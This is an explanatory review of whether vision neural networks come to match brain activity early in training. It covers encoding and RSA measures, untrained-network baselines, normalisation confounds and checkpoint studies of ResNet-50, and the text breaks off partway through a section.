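# Do vision networks become similar to brain activity early in training, and what does that mean for using them as models of the brain?

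## How similarity between a network and the brain is measured during training

A deep neural network for vision passes an image through many layers of simple units to produce an output such as the label "dog". Its connection weights start out random. Training adjusts them, one small batch of images at a time, until most of the outputs are right. Over the past decade, neuroscientists have found that responses inside these networks predict activity in the human and monkey visual cortex better than earlier kinds of model did, and many now use the networks as models of the brain.

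Most of these are task-optimised models, which researchers train only to do a task, usually naming the object in a photograph, without giving them any brain data. Afterwards they compare the network's internal responses with brain recordings. Brains also had to become good at recognising objects, so a network that learns the same skill may arrive at a similar solution. Yamins and colleagues gave this idea early support in 2014, when they found that more accurate models predicted high-level visual cortex better. That finding makes it easy to assume that getting better at the task makes a network more like the brain. Scholte, Smidi and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional neural networks align early in training with neural representations*, separate a strong version of this assumption from a weak one. The strong version holds that a network with more skill at a task should match the brain better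 in general, while the weak version limits the benefit to the parts of the brain that take part in that task. Neither version predicts that the match will get worse as training continues.

Researchers can test whether skill at a task makes a network match the brain by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the network's weights saved at different points during training. Within one training run, the architecture, images and task stay the same while the network's skill grows. Comparing finished networks is a less direct test because they tend to differ in architecture, training images and length of training all at once. If skill produces the match to the brain, the two should rise together. If the match levels off after the first pass through the training images while accuracy keeps climbing for dozens more, the match must depend largely on something other than skill. The result depends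 partly on how researchers score the match and on what they count as early.

### The brain recordings

Brain alignment means any score of how closely a network's internal responses to images match recorded brain responses to the same images. Most of the recordings come from the ventral stream, the chain of visual areas that supports object recognition. Signals from the eyes reach the cortex at V1, where neurons respond to small local features such as an edge at a particular angle. They then pass through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT), where many neurons respond to whole objects.

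Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which follows neural activity after a delay of several seconds. It divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, each of which pools the activity of many neurons. fMRI is good at showing where activity happens but poor at showing when. Electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head, follow activity almost by the millisecond but mix signals from different places. Electrodes inside the cortex record the firing of single neurons or small clusters with fine detail in both space and time, but they cover only a few hundred sites or so. In this literature, they are usually implanted in macaques.

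Studies often use the same few public datasets. The Natural Scenes Dataset contains fMRI from eight people who each viewed roughly 9,000 to 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes, most of them three times. The THINGS recordings use pictures from a shared database of 1,854 kinds of object. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports fMRI from three people who viewed 8,740 of the pictures and MEG from four others who viewed 22,448. Other groups have added EEG and macaque recordings. The third source is a set of macaque recordings used in Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by their match to the brain. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2019) used 88 recording sites in V4 and 168 in IT. The monkeys saw 2,560 images, each of a single object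 pasted onto a random natural background, so these pictures are much less natural than those in the human datasets.

All of these recordings come from mature brains. Comparing them with checkpoints from a network that is still learning therefore cannot by itself show that the network and the brain develop in similar ways.

### The encoding score

To compute the encoding score, also called neural predictivity, researchers fit a linear regression that predicts brain responses to images from one layer of a network. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured responses on images not used to fit the regression.

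The procedure begins with the choice of a layer. The researcher shows the network $n$ images and writes down the activation of each of the layer's $d$ units, which gives a table $X$ with one row per image. The brain responses to the same images form a second table, $Y$, with one column per voxel or recording site. The regression then looks for a table of weights, $W$, that turns the first into the second, so that $XW$ comes close to $Y$. A layer can easily have more units than there are images, and an unrestricted regression would then fit the noise perfectly and predict new images badly. Ridge regression deals with this by adding a penalty:

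$$\min_W \; \lVert Y - XW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second grows with the size of the weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it penalizes large weights. Researchers usually choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation. They fit the regression on some of the images, test it on others, and keep the value that predicts best.

With the weights fixed, the researcher feeds the network held-out images, predicts the brain's response to each, and correlates the predicted and measured responses for each voxel. The raw score is the average correlation across voxels.

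The last step corrects the score for noise in the brain data. The same person's brain responds a little differently each time the same picture appears, and no model can predict that variation. The noise ceiling is the highest score any model could reach despite it. Hebart and colleagues estimated the ceiling by showing 100 of the fMRI images and 200 of the MEG images again in each of 12 sessions. The corrected score is the raw correlation divided by the ceiling, so a raw correlation of 0.40 with a ceiling of 0.50 gives 0.80.

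Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, follow these steps for eight datasets. The average ceilings they list range from 0.30 for one set of EEG recordings to 0.98 for one set of macaque recordings, so raw scores from different techniques are not comparable. Scores on the same dataset may not be comparable either. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, studied a network that learns from images without labels, and report an average score of 0.09 on the Natural Scenes Dataset after training. Gokce and colleagues report 0.69 on that dataset for a linear mapping. The 0.09 is a raw correlation from an analysis that extends well beyond visual cortex (the best single voxel reached 0.45), while the 0.69 is a corrected score from voxels that respond reliably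 to images. Most of the gap probably comes from these choices rather than from differences between the networks.

Dividing by the noise ceiling affects the size of the measured alignment more than its timing. Each voxel's ceiling is constant during training, so the division scales up that voxel's training curve without changing when it peaks or reaches its midpoint.

### Representational similarity analysis

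Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems, such as a brain area and a network layer, without fitting a mapping from one to the other. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the standard procedure. For every pair of images, the researcher computes how much the brain area's two response patterns differ, commonly as one minus the correlation between them, and records the results in a table. The researcher then makes a second table in the same way from the network layer's responses. The RSA score is the correlation between the two tables.

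Suppose there are four images: a dog, a cat, a car and a truck. In some brain area the patterns for dog and cat correlate at 0.8, so their dissimilarity is 0.2. With invented numbers for the other pairs, the comparison might look like this:

| Pair | Brain dissimilarity | Brain rank | Network dissimilarity | Network rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 2 |
| car–truck | 0.3 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
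| cat–car | 0.8 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| dog–car | 0.9 | 4 | 0.7 | 5 |
| dog–truck | 1.0 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 |
| cat–truck | 1.1 | 6 | 0.9 | 6 |

Both systems put the two animals close together and the two vehicles close together, and separate the animals from the vehicles. Their rankings differ only in the order within two pairs of neighbouring rows. Four ranks are therefore off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4, and Spearman's rank correlation is $1 - (6 \times 4)/(6 \times 35)$, or about 0.89.

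Real tables are much larger. The 872 scenes that Scholte and colleagues took from the Natural Scenes Dataset make nearly 380,000 pairs. Nili and colleagues recommend comparing the ranks of the dissimilarities, because there is no good reason to expect dissimilarities in an fMRI signal to be strictly proportional to those in a model. Scholte and colleagues instead correlate the dissimilarities themselves.

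RSA has its own noise ceiling, estimated by comparing people with each other. Correlating each person's table with the average of everyone's tables gives an upper estimate, because the average includes that person's own noise. Leaving that person out of the average gives a lower estimate.

The method is attractive because it doesn't require researchers to decide which voxel corresponds to which unit. Comparing activity patterns directly would require such a mapping, and generally separate data to establish it (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013, *Representational geometry*).

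### What each measure leaves out

The regression behind an encoding score can reweight features almost freely. If only twenty of a layer's thousand units carry what a voxel in V4 responds to, the regression can amplify those twenty and mute the rest. A high score therefore shows that the information is present in the layer in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It says little about how prominent that information is. (The ridge penalty does set some limit, because a faint feature needs a large weight and large weights are costly.)

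RSA uses every unit's activity without reweighting it, so whatever dominates the layer's activity also dominates the dissimilarities. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two networks that have both learned to detect oriented edges. One has about the same number of units for each angle, while most of the other's units detect a single angle. The networks have the same features but would produce quite different dissimilarity tables. Storrs and colleagues call this having "the right features in the wrong proportions". To measure its effect, they reduced each layer to 100 components, weighted these to fit human IT, and tested the result on images and people that the fit had not used. The match improved by 124%, which suggests that a good part of the mismatch plain RSA finds between trained networks and IT comes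 from the proportions of their features.

Late in training, a growing share of a layer's activity may reflect the distinctions the network needs to predict its labels, while the features it learned earlier remain. The RSA score could then fall while the encoding score stays flat, so two studies could report these different results without contradicting each other.

An encoding score may also stop rising during training because the measure can no longer detect improvement, even if the network is still becoming more brain-like. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, scored 47 fully trained models against fMRI from people watching short videos, using linear regression and RSA. They compared the scores with how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. With linear regression, the best models matched or beat this benchmark in almost every brain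 area, but their RSA scores showed no such sign of saturation.

RSA's strictness also has drawbacks. Its raw scores are often very small. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reports scores below 0.10 at V1 and cautions against comparing them with encoding scores. RSA scores can also depend on technical settings, such as the normalisation convention examined in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026). It is therefore sensible to report both RSA and encoding scores, as *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) does, with RSA as the main result and ridge regression as the check.

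### Which layer to score

Each layer of a network gets its own score for a given brain area. In trained networks, the scores differ greatly between layers, in a fairly orderly way. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* (2023) describes a typical case, in which the earlier half of a network's layers predicted V4 better and the later half predicted IT better. Storrs and colleagues found that the match to human IT peaked about one half to three quarters of the way through trained networks, but hardly varied between layers in untrained networks, which still have their random starting weights.

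Studies usually report the score of the best-matching layer for each brain area. Choosing that layer with the same images used for the final score would inflate it, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. Gokce et al. and Höfling et al. therefore choose the layer using the fitting images, not the test images.

The measured change in similarity during training also depends on when the researcher chooses which layer to compare with the brain. Suppose that after one epoch (one full pass through the training images) an early layer scores 0.30 against some brain area and a late layer scores 0.20, and that by the end of training they score 0.28 and 0.32. A researcher who picks the best layer at each checkpoint sees similarity rise from 0.30 to 0.32 and concludes that nearly all of it was there after one epoch. A researcher who picks the best layer of the finished network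 and uses it at every checkpoint sees a rise from 0.20 to 0.32. Scholte and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting four blocks of layers separately, but readers then have four curves to interpret for each brain area.

### What counts as early

Three definitions of "early" are in use or close at hand. Scholte and colleagues look at the epoch at which alignment peaks. Raugel and colleagues use the half-time, the training step at which a score first reaches half of its final value. A third option is the share of the learned gain. If $S_0$ is the untrained network's score, $S_t$ the score at some checkpoint and $S_T$ the final score, this share is

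$$\frac{S_t - S_0}{S_T - S_0}$$

If the untrained network already scores above zero, it reaches half of its final score (the half-time) before it has made half of its learned gain. In the DINOv3 study, the encoding score rises from 0.03 to 0.09 over training. Half of the final score is 0.045, and at that point the network has made only a quarter of its learned gain.

An invented run of 90 epochs on ImageNet, the standard collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs, shows how far the definitions can diverge:

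| Epoch | Share of the run | Images seen | Alignment | Share of learned gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0.20 | 0% |
| 1 | 1% | 1.3 million | 0.22 | 20% |
| 10 | 11% | 13 million | 0.25 | 50% |
| 30 | 33% | 38 million | 0.28 | 80% |
| 60 | 67% | 77 million | 0.31 | 110% |
| 90 | 100% | 115 million | 0.30 | 100% |

The untrained network already scores above 0.15, which is half of the final value, so the half-time is zero. The network reaches half of its learned gain at epoch 10 and its peak at epoch 60, two thirds of the way through training. Depending on which measure is used, this network could accurately be described as aligned from the start, aligned early or aligned late.

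Progress during training can't be measured as a share of the total gain in similarity when the score ends lower than it started. In *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026), a small network's RSA score at V1 fell from 0.053 to 0.012 in the first epoch and had recovered only to 0.023 by epoch 40, so the untrained network had the highest score. Those scores came from test images 224 pixels wide. With 32-pixel images, the size the network had trained on, the score in the same run ended almost exactly where it began.

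Widely spaced checkpoints can also miss the peak in similarity. Scholte and colleagues saved one per epoch, so if similarity appears to peak at "epoch 1", it could have been higher at some point during the first 1.28 million images.

Progress through training can be measured as a share of the run, in epochs, or by the number of images seen, counting repeats. The share of the run depends on when the researchers decided to stop, so a moment at 10% of one run would fall at 1% of a run ten times longer. Epochs depend on the size of the training set. The number of images seen is the best of the three for comparing studies, and it can change the comparison considerably. The networks that Scholte and colleagues trained for 90 epochs had completed about 1% of their run after the first epoch. Raugel and colleagues put the half-time of their encoding score at about 2% of the DINOv3 run, which is 800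 million images, roughly seven times as many as Scholte and colleagues' networks saw in their entire training.

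## Untrained networks as the starting point

A network's alignment with brain activity before training determines how much alignment it can still gain. Untrained networks score above zero in many comparisons. For V1, researchers have disagreed for years about whether training improves alignment.

A network with random weights still responds systematically to images. In a convolutional network, each unit in the first layer receives input from one small patch of the image, and the network applies the same filter to every patch. Even if its nine weights are random, a 3-by-3 filter will respond differently to a bright wall and a dark doorway, and its output will vary more over gravel than over clear sky. Pooling then summarises neighbouring outputs and passes a coarser map to the next layer. An untrained network therefore keeps a good deal of information about where an image is bright, dark or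 busy, and V1 responds to these properties too.

Architectural bias is the structure that designers build into a network before it learns. Some of its resemblance to the brain is deliberate. Farahat (2025) points out in *On the predictive and explanative roles of deep neural networks in neuroscience* that the local connections in convolutional networks mimic the visual cortex, and that pooling is inspired by a type of cell found there.

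### Early comparisons of trained and untrained networks

In *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016) tried to separate the effects of architecture from those of training. They recorded fMRI and MEG from 15 people who viewed 118 photographs of objects, and used RSA to compare the recordings with an eight-layer network trained to recognise 683 kinds of object. They then repeated the comparison with a copy of the network with random weights.

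The untrained network matched V1 better than the trained network did, but matched IT worse. The MEG results fit this pattern, because the untrained network's match to brain activity fell significantly behind the trained network's about 166 milliseconds after a picture appeared. This suggests that training mattered more for the later stages of visual processing.

Architecture alone made the network somewhat similar to the brain, but its layers matched the brain's processing stages in order only with training. In the trained network, later layers tended to match later brain activity, with a correlation of 0.35 between a layer's position and the time of its best match. In the untrained network this correlation was −0.6, so later layers tended to match earlier activity.

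Cichy and colleagues included two further controls that studies of this kind often leave out. They trained one copy of the network on photographs with randomly assigned labels and another on images of pure noise. Both copies matched V1 and IT to some extent, but less well than the network that had learned real object categories, and neither showed the brain-like ordering of layers. Adjusting the weights was therefore not enough to improve the match, which also depended on what the network learned.

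In 2020, Truzzi and Cusack reported that an untrained version of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, matched IT better than the trained version. This directly challenged the idea that learning to recognise objects makes a network brain-like, because IT is where training ought to help most.

Storrs and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions of nine architectures with fMRI from 24 people who viewed 62 images. When they tested layers individually, only five of the nine networks had any layer that matched human IT significantly better after training, even by a lenient statistical test. The benefit of training was clearer when they reweighted the features within each layer and combined all of a network's layers into one prediction. Overall, they report that trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones.

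The reweighting helped the trained networks more than the untrained ones. If untrained networks had the right features, only in the wrong proportions, reweighting should have helped them catch up. Training on photographs therefore seems to create features that matter for IT and that random networks lack.

"Untrained" doesn't always mean the same thing. Storrs and colleagues replaced each layer's weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as that layer's trained weights. Their untrained networks therefore kept a small trace of training and are not quite the same as networks at epoch 0 of a training run. This probably matters little for their main result, but it matters when using the score as the first point on a training curve.

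### How far architecture alone can go

An ordinary untrained network may not show all that its architecture can do, because it contains only a limited sample of random features. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* describes a 2025 experiment in which Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner built untrained convolutional networks, vision transformers (which divide an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other) and fully connected networks (in which each unit receives input from the entire previous layer). They increased the number of features in the last layer by orders of magnitude, then used a linear mapping to predict responses in macaque V4 and IT and in early, middle and high-level human visual cortex.

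Of the three types, convolutional networks benefited most from the extra width and came close to pretrained models. These networks shrink the image's spatial map from layer to layer while adding features at each position. Both steps are part of the architecture and require no training on images.

Some learning still took place, though, because the researchers fitted the linear mapping to brain data. A larger pool of random features is also likely to contain more that are useful for the regression. If only one random feature in a thousand resembles what an IT neuron responds to, a network with a hundred thousand features will contain about a hundred useful ones, and the regression can pick them out. Farahat likewise warns that linear regression scores can depend on the number of predictor features. A high encoding score for a very wide untrained network is therefore weak evidence that the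 network as a whole organises images the way the brain does.

Farahat's own work found a sharper difference between brain areas. Convolutional networks with random weights predicted responses well in early visual cortex, provided the models were complex enough, but not in late visual cortex. The two lines of work agree that architecture accounts for much of the match to early areas, but their results for V4 and IT are harder to reconcile. Part of the difference may come from the very large last layers in the Kazemian experiment, and part may come from the choice of trained networks for comparison, since an untrained network can more easily come close to the performance of a modest trained network than a strong one.

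Researchers can also make an untrained network more similar to the brain by using brain data to choose its architecture. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* (2025) used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varied the design of convolutional networks and kept the variants that matched the brain best. The resulting networks scored higher than pretrained classifiers on both regression and RSA, even with random weights. This shows how much architecture can matter, but the scores are a poor estimate of where an ordinary training run begins because the search selected the networks for brain alignment.

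An intermediate approach fixes some parts of the network and trains the rest. *Spatial filters in neural network models of visual cortex* proposes a convolutional network with predefined wavelet filters, which respond to patterns of a particular size and orientation. Training only determines how the network combines their outputs. On this view, the filters can be built in, and learning is needed mainly to combine them. That would fit with untrained networks doing better in early areas, where neurons respond to simple local patterns, than in IT.

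### A reported collapse after one epoch

None of these studies followed a network from its random starting weights through training. In 2026, Nils Leutenegger, an independent researcher, published a series of papers that did. They show how easily technical choices can create or remove an effect of training.

The series began in April with a comparison of finished networks. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* used a small network with three convolutional layers, which Leutenegger trained on 8,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. Some copies learned by backpropagation, the standard method, which works out how much each weight contributed to the network's error and adjusts it accordingly. Others used methods that are meant to be more biologically plausible:

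- Feedback alignment sends the error back through fixed random connections.
- Predictive coding adjusts weights to reduce the mismatch between neighbouring layers' activity and predictions of it.
- Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) adjusts a connection according to the relative timing of activity on either side of it.

The brain data were three people's fMRI responses to 720 of the THINGS pictures. In the paper's current version, the untrained network has an RSA score of 0.053 at V1, compared with 0.022 for the network trained with backpropagation. The trained network classified 75% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the untrained one was at the chance level of 10%, so similarity to V1 seemed to fall as classification improved.

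In May, Leutenegger (2026), in *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment*, looked at when the loss occurred, using checkpoints from epochs 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40. With backpropagation, the score at V1 fell from 0.102 to 0.011 after a single epoch. An epoch in this experiment was only 8,000 images, or about 63 updates to the weights. (The scores are higher than in the April comparison partly because Leutenegger took the best layer at each checkpoint, whereas the later analyses use the same layer throughout.)

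The other learning rules appeared to reduce alignment less. In the first epoch, the score fell by about half with feedback alignment, 31% with STDP and 25% with predictive coding. Leutenegger proposed that untrained networks capture simple visual statistics through their architecture, and that backpropagation quickly changes the early layers to suit the task. Rules that rely on local signals would then preserve more of the original structure. If this were right, alignment with V1 would be highest before training starts, and the learning rule would determine how much of it remains.

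Much of this account did not last. The first problem was a programming error involving batch normalisation, a step that rescales each unit's activity using its mean and spread. A network computes these statistics from the current batch of images during training, but should use values accumulated over training when it is tested. The predictive-coding and STDP networks stayed in training mode, so they rescaled each batch of test images using that batch's own statistics. This concealed any drift in the networks' activity, which was part of what the analysis was supposed to measure.

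Correcting the error barely changed the results for backpropagation and feedback alignment, but it overturned the claim that local learning rules protect V1 alignment. In a re-analysis with fixed layers, predictive coding had originally shown almost no change in V1 alignment over 40 epochs (+0.001). After the correction, it lost 0.040, compared with 0.031 for backpropagation. STDP went from a gain of 0.004 to a loss of 0.018.

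The repaired result for predictive coding is itself suspicious. The weights in that network's first layer moved by only about 2% of their initial size over the whole run, and it is hard to see how such a small change could remove most of the network's similarity to V1. Leutenegger suspects that the stored batch-normalisation statistics are responsible, although the papers don't test this directly. If so, a network's measured similarity to V1 can fall during training even when the features it detects hardly change.

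### The effect of image size

The next problem was that the networks had trained on images 32 pixels wide, but Leutenegger, following common practice, had tested them on images 224 pixels wide. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* repeated the tests at six image sizes. At 224 pixels, the untrained network scored 0.030 higher than the backpropagation network at V1. The gap shrank steadily at smaller sizes and was gone at 32 pixels, where the difference was −0.001. The training curves described earlier also show a net loss at 224 pixels and none at 32.

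A plausible reason is that image size changes what a filter detects. A 3-by-3 filter covers about 9% of the width of a 32-pixel image but only 1.3% of the width of a 224-pixel image. A filter trained to detect the edge of a car door in a small image might respond to specks of texture in a large one. Random filters don't have this problem because they haven't been tuned to any scale.

The cause is still unclear after Leutenegger's follow-up tests. Two networks trained at 224 pixels, ResNet-50 (convolutional) and Swin-Tiny (a transformer), also matched V1 better with smaller pictures, so a mismatch between training and testing sizes doesn't fully explain the problem. Leutenegger also shrank the pictures to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, which removes fine detail but keeps the large format. The untrained network's lead was then 0.035, slightly more than with the original pictures, so fine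 detail wasn't the cause.

At 32 pixels, networks trained with predictive coding and feedback alignment still scored 0.025 and 0.021 below the untrained network. The gap disappeared for backpropagation, but only when V1 was compared with the first layer. With each network's best layer, the untrained network still scored 0.011 higher.

### How normalisation creates an advantage for untrained networks

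In November, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* traced most of the remaining effect to how Leutenegger had normalised the brain data. The paper adds a second dataset, the Natural Scenes Dataset, with 515 images that all eight participants had seen three times. It also adds ridge regression, which Leutenegger had planned in advance as the main analysis.

With ridge regression, the trained network scored higher than the untrained one in both datasets. Leutenegger divided the first layer's output into grids of different sizes, from a single average over the whole image to an 8-by-8 grid that keeps some information about position. The trained network scored higher at every grid size tested, and in the Natural Scenes Dataset it did so for all eight people.

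The RSA results depended on how the analysis was done. Leutenegger ran 28 distinct analyses, varying how to normalise the voxels, how to normalise the network's units and how to measure the distance between two response patterns. In THINGS, five analyses clearly favoured the untrained network, nine clearly favoured the trained one and 14 were inconclusive. In the Natural Scenes Dataset with its standard normalisation, none favoured the untrained network and 13 favoured the trained one.

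The table shows the untrained network's score minus the trained network's score at V1, so a positive number means the untrained network scored higher. The RSA rows all use correlation distance.

| Analysis | THINGS | Natural Scenes Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, 4-by-4 grid | −0.043 | −0.054 |
| RSA, voxels not normalised | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| RSA, voxels normalised over all sessions | +0.030 | −0.012 |
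| RSA, voxels normalised within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |
| RSA, voxels not normalised, network units standardised | +0.002 | −0.004 |
| RSA, voxels not normalised, amplitude removed from both tables | +0.021 | −0.009 |

Some voxels are more active on average than others, whatever picture is on the screen. Together, these averages form a profile that is present in the brain's response to every picture. Normalising each voxel within a scanning session subtracts its average, which removes the profile.

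If the profile stays in, it affects the correlation between any two response patterns. Pictures differ in how closely the response they evoke follows the shared profile. Leutenegger calls this the response amplitude, and in V1 it tends to be higher for pictures with more contrast. Two pictures with high amplitudes both produce patterns that look like the profile, so their patterns correlate strongly with each other even if one picture shows a zebra and the other a bookcase. Writing $g_i$ for the amplitude of picture $i$, a dissimilarity table based on amplitude alone would be

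$$A_{ij} = 2 - g_i - g_j$$

Two pictures with amplitudes of 0.9 would have a dissimilarity of 0.2, while two with amplitudes of 0.5 would have a dissimilarity of 1.0. The content of the pictures affects their dissimilarity only by changing their amplitudes.

The real brain data came close to this extreme. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, the V1 dissimilarity table correlated at 0.88 with the table predicted from amplitude without normalisation, and at 0.07 after normalisation within sessions. The equivalent profile in a network is its units' average activations, and each picture has an equivalent amplitude. The untrained network's dissimilarity table correlated at 0.56 with its amplitude table, compared with 0.21 for the trained network.

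So the brain's table and the untrained network's table resembled each other largely because amplitude dominated both. The untrained network was no better at matching which pictures had high amplitudes in the brain, as the two networks' correlations were nearly equal (0.189 and 0.187). Amplitude made up a larger part of the untrained network's table, which raised its RSA score.

To check this, Leutenegger used regression to remove the amplitude structure from both the brain's table and the network's, then correlated what was left. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, the untrained network went from leading by 0.116 to trailing by 0.009. Ridge regression avoids the problem because it fits a separate constant for each voxel, which absorbs the voxel's average.

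In the original THINGS analysis, Leutenegger normalised each voxel over all of a person's trials, which came from 12 sessions, but the 720 pictures analysed all came from a single session. That session's averages differed from the overall averages, so the normalisation left a shared profile in the responses. Subtracting this profile cut the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005.

The strongest evidence for this account is a successful prediction. Before downloading the unnormalised Natural Scenes data, Leutenegger recorded a prediction that leaving out normalisation would give the untrained network an advantage there too, and it did in all eight people. A successful prediction is much more persuasive than an explanation fitted to a known result, although 24 of the paper's 88 advance predictions failed, and Leutenegger wrote many of them after seeing earlier results.

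Some of the THINGS results remain unexplained. The untrained network still led by 0.021 after amplitude was removed from the unnormalised data. It also led by 0.023 when Leutenegger measured Euclidean distance, which does not change when a common profile is subtracted. Neither effect appeared in the Natural Scenes Dataset, so both could be specific to pictures of isolated objects or to the three participants.

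An untrained network's RSA score can also depend on its batch-normalisation statistics. In one person's THINGS data, Leutenegger compared two untrained networks with identical convolutional weights but different batch-normalisation statistics. Their RSA scores differed by 0.047, more than the original gap between trained and untrained networks, while their ridge regression scores differed by only 0.002. Researchers who report RSA for an untrained network therefore need to state how they set those statistics, because "random weights" doesn't fully describe the model.

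The November analysis also weakens the earlier explanation based on image size. After Leutenegger standardised the network's units, the gap grew by only 0.002 between 32 and 224 pixels, compared with 0.031 before. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, the trained network was ahead at every size. But the new analysis covers only untrained and fully trained networks, so it does not retest the sharp drop after one epoch. Given how the comparison at the end of training changed, that drop is weak evidence that learning makes a network less like V1. Cichy and colleagues also based their fMRI comparison on correlations between response patterns, so their finding that an untrained network matched V1 better may be affected by the same problem.

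### What the starting score means in early and late areas

Even if training does help at V1, it may not help much. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, ridge regression with the 4-by-4 grid gave the untrained network a score of 0.342 and the trained network 0.395. The untrained network already had 87% of the final score, so the half-time (the training time needed to reach half the final score) would be zero.

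A much simpler model scored higher than either, at 0.417. Leutenegger built it from the brightness and local contrast in each cell of the same grid, which gives 32 numbers per picture, compared with 512 from the network. The simpler model also beat every network at V1 in THINGS, including those trained with the other learning rules. The high starting score at V1 may therefore reflect little more than the network and V1 both responding to brightness and contrast. It doesn't require the network to share any of V1's more specific features, such as its sensitivity to edges at particular angles.

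This makes V1 a poor place to test whether training produces alignment early. A curve that starts near its final value can rise only slightly, and a small artefact can make it fall instead. A flat curve might mean that the architecture alone is enough to match V1, or that the measurement mostly picks up brightness and contrast and misses what the network learns. A simple baseline like Leutenegger's helps to separate these possibilities. If the fully trained network can't beat it, the comparison hasn't shown that the network captures anything about V1 beyond the baseline's two properties.

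Leutenegger's networks had three convolutional layers and trained on a tiny fraction of the images that a standard vision network sees, so this result may not extend to larger networks, which might learn much more that is relevant to V1. Results from six larger networks trained on ImageNet are somewhat reassuring. With the standard normalisation of the Natural Scenes data, the trained version of each scored higher than its untrained version on RSA at V1, by between 0.005 and 0.057. However, Leutenegger did not test those six with ridge regression. One person also did the whole series using closely related code, so replication by another group would be valuable.

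Training has a clearer effect in later areas. In an object-selective region of the Natural Scenes data, Leutenegger's trained network scored higher than the untrained one under ridge regression in all eight people, by 0.022 with the 4-by-4 grid. The brightness-and-contrast baseline scored below both networks there, so simple image statistics can't explain the result. In THINGS, the trained network had a small lead under RSA in object-selective cortex at every image size, and standardising the network's units did not remove it. Results from Cichy and colleagues, Storrs and colleagues and Farahat are in the same direction, with different networks and different people.

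The very wide untrained networks in the Kazemian experiment and Truzzi and Cusack's result for AlexNet are the main reasons for caution about later areas. They suggest that an untrained network can also score high in IT if it has enough random features or the comparison happens to suit it. For networks of ordinary width, though, most of the evidence suggests a real gap in IT between the untrained and the fully trained network. Comparing those two endpoints gives the size of the gap but can't show when during training the score rises.

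## Checkpoints of networks trained on labelled images

To find out when alignment rises, researchers have to score the same network repeatedly as it learns. A handful of studies have done this with networks trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. In most of them, alignment rises early, but the results differ on what happens afterwards and how closely alignment follows accuracy.

### Five networks over 90 epochs

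Scholte and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained five copies of the convolutional network ResNet-50 for 90 epochs, each from different random weights. They used RSA to compare checkpoints from throughout training with fMRI and EEG recordings.

ResNet-50 groups its layers into four blocks, and the researchers scored the output of each block separately. The fMRI data came from the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset and covered V1, V4 and the parahippocampal place area, a region further along the visual system that responds strongly to scenes. The EEG data came from ten other people who viewed THINGS pictures. The researchers used 17 electrodes over the back of the head, averaged the responses to all pictures of the same kind of object, and analysed the signal 80, 170 and 300 milliseconds after a picture appeared. The signal at 80 milliseconds mostly reflects the first stages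 of visual processing. Comparing each block with each of the three brain areas and each of the three EEG time points gave 24 training curves.

In the fMRI data, blocks 1 and 2 matched all three areas best after the first epoch, and their match then declined or stayed about the same. Across all blocks and epochs, the best match to V1 came from block 1 after one epoch, the best match to the scene area from block 4 after one epoch, and the best match to V4 from block 4 after nine epochs.

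In the EEG data, alignment at 80 milliseconds was highest before training in every block. At 170 and 300 milliseconds, alignment rose substantially during the first epoch, then stayed flat or declined in most blocks.

Scholte and colleagues conclude that most of the alignment had developed after one to three epochs, when the networks were still far from their final accuracy. After the first epoch, they saw no clear relationship between gains in accuracy and changes in alignment.

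Alignment appeared early for two different reasons. At 170 and 300 milliseconds, the networks gained much of their alignment during the first epoch by quickly learning something that made them more brain-like. At 80 milliseconds, training did not improve alignment, and the whole match came from the architecture. The 80-millisecond result needs some caution, because a response profile shared by all pictures can give untrained networks an artificial lead in RSA, as *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* showed for fMRI, and Scholte and colleagues do not say how they normalised the EEG channels.

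### The block that keeps improving

Block 3 is the main exception. Its match to the fMRI data rose consistently over training, and its match to the EEG at 170 and 300 milliseconds was still rising in the final epoch. Block 2's match to the EEG at 300 milliseconds also kept improving.

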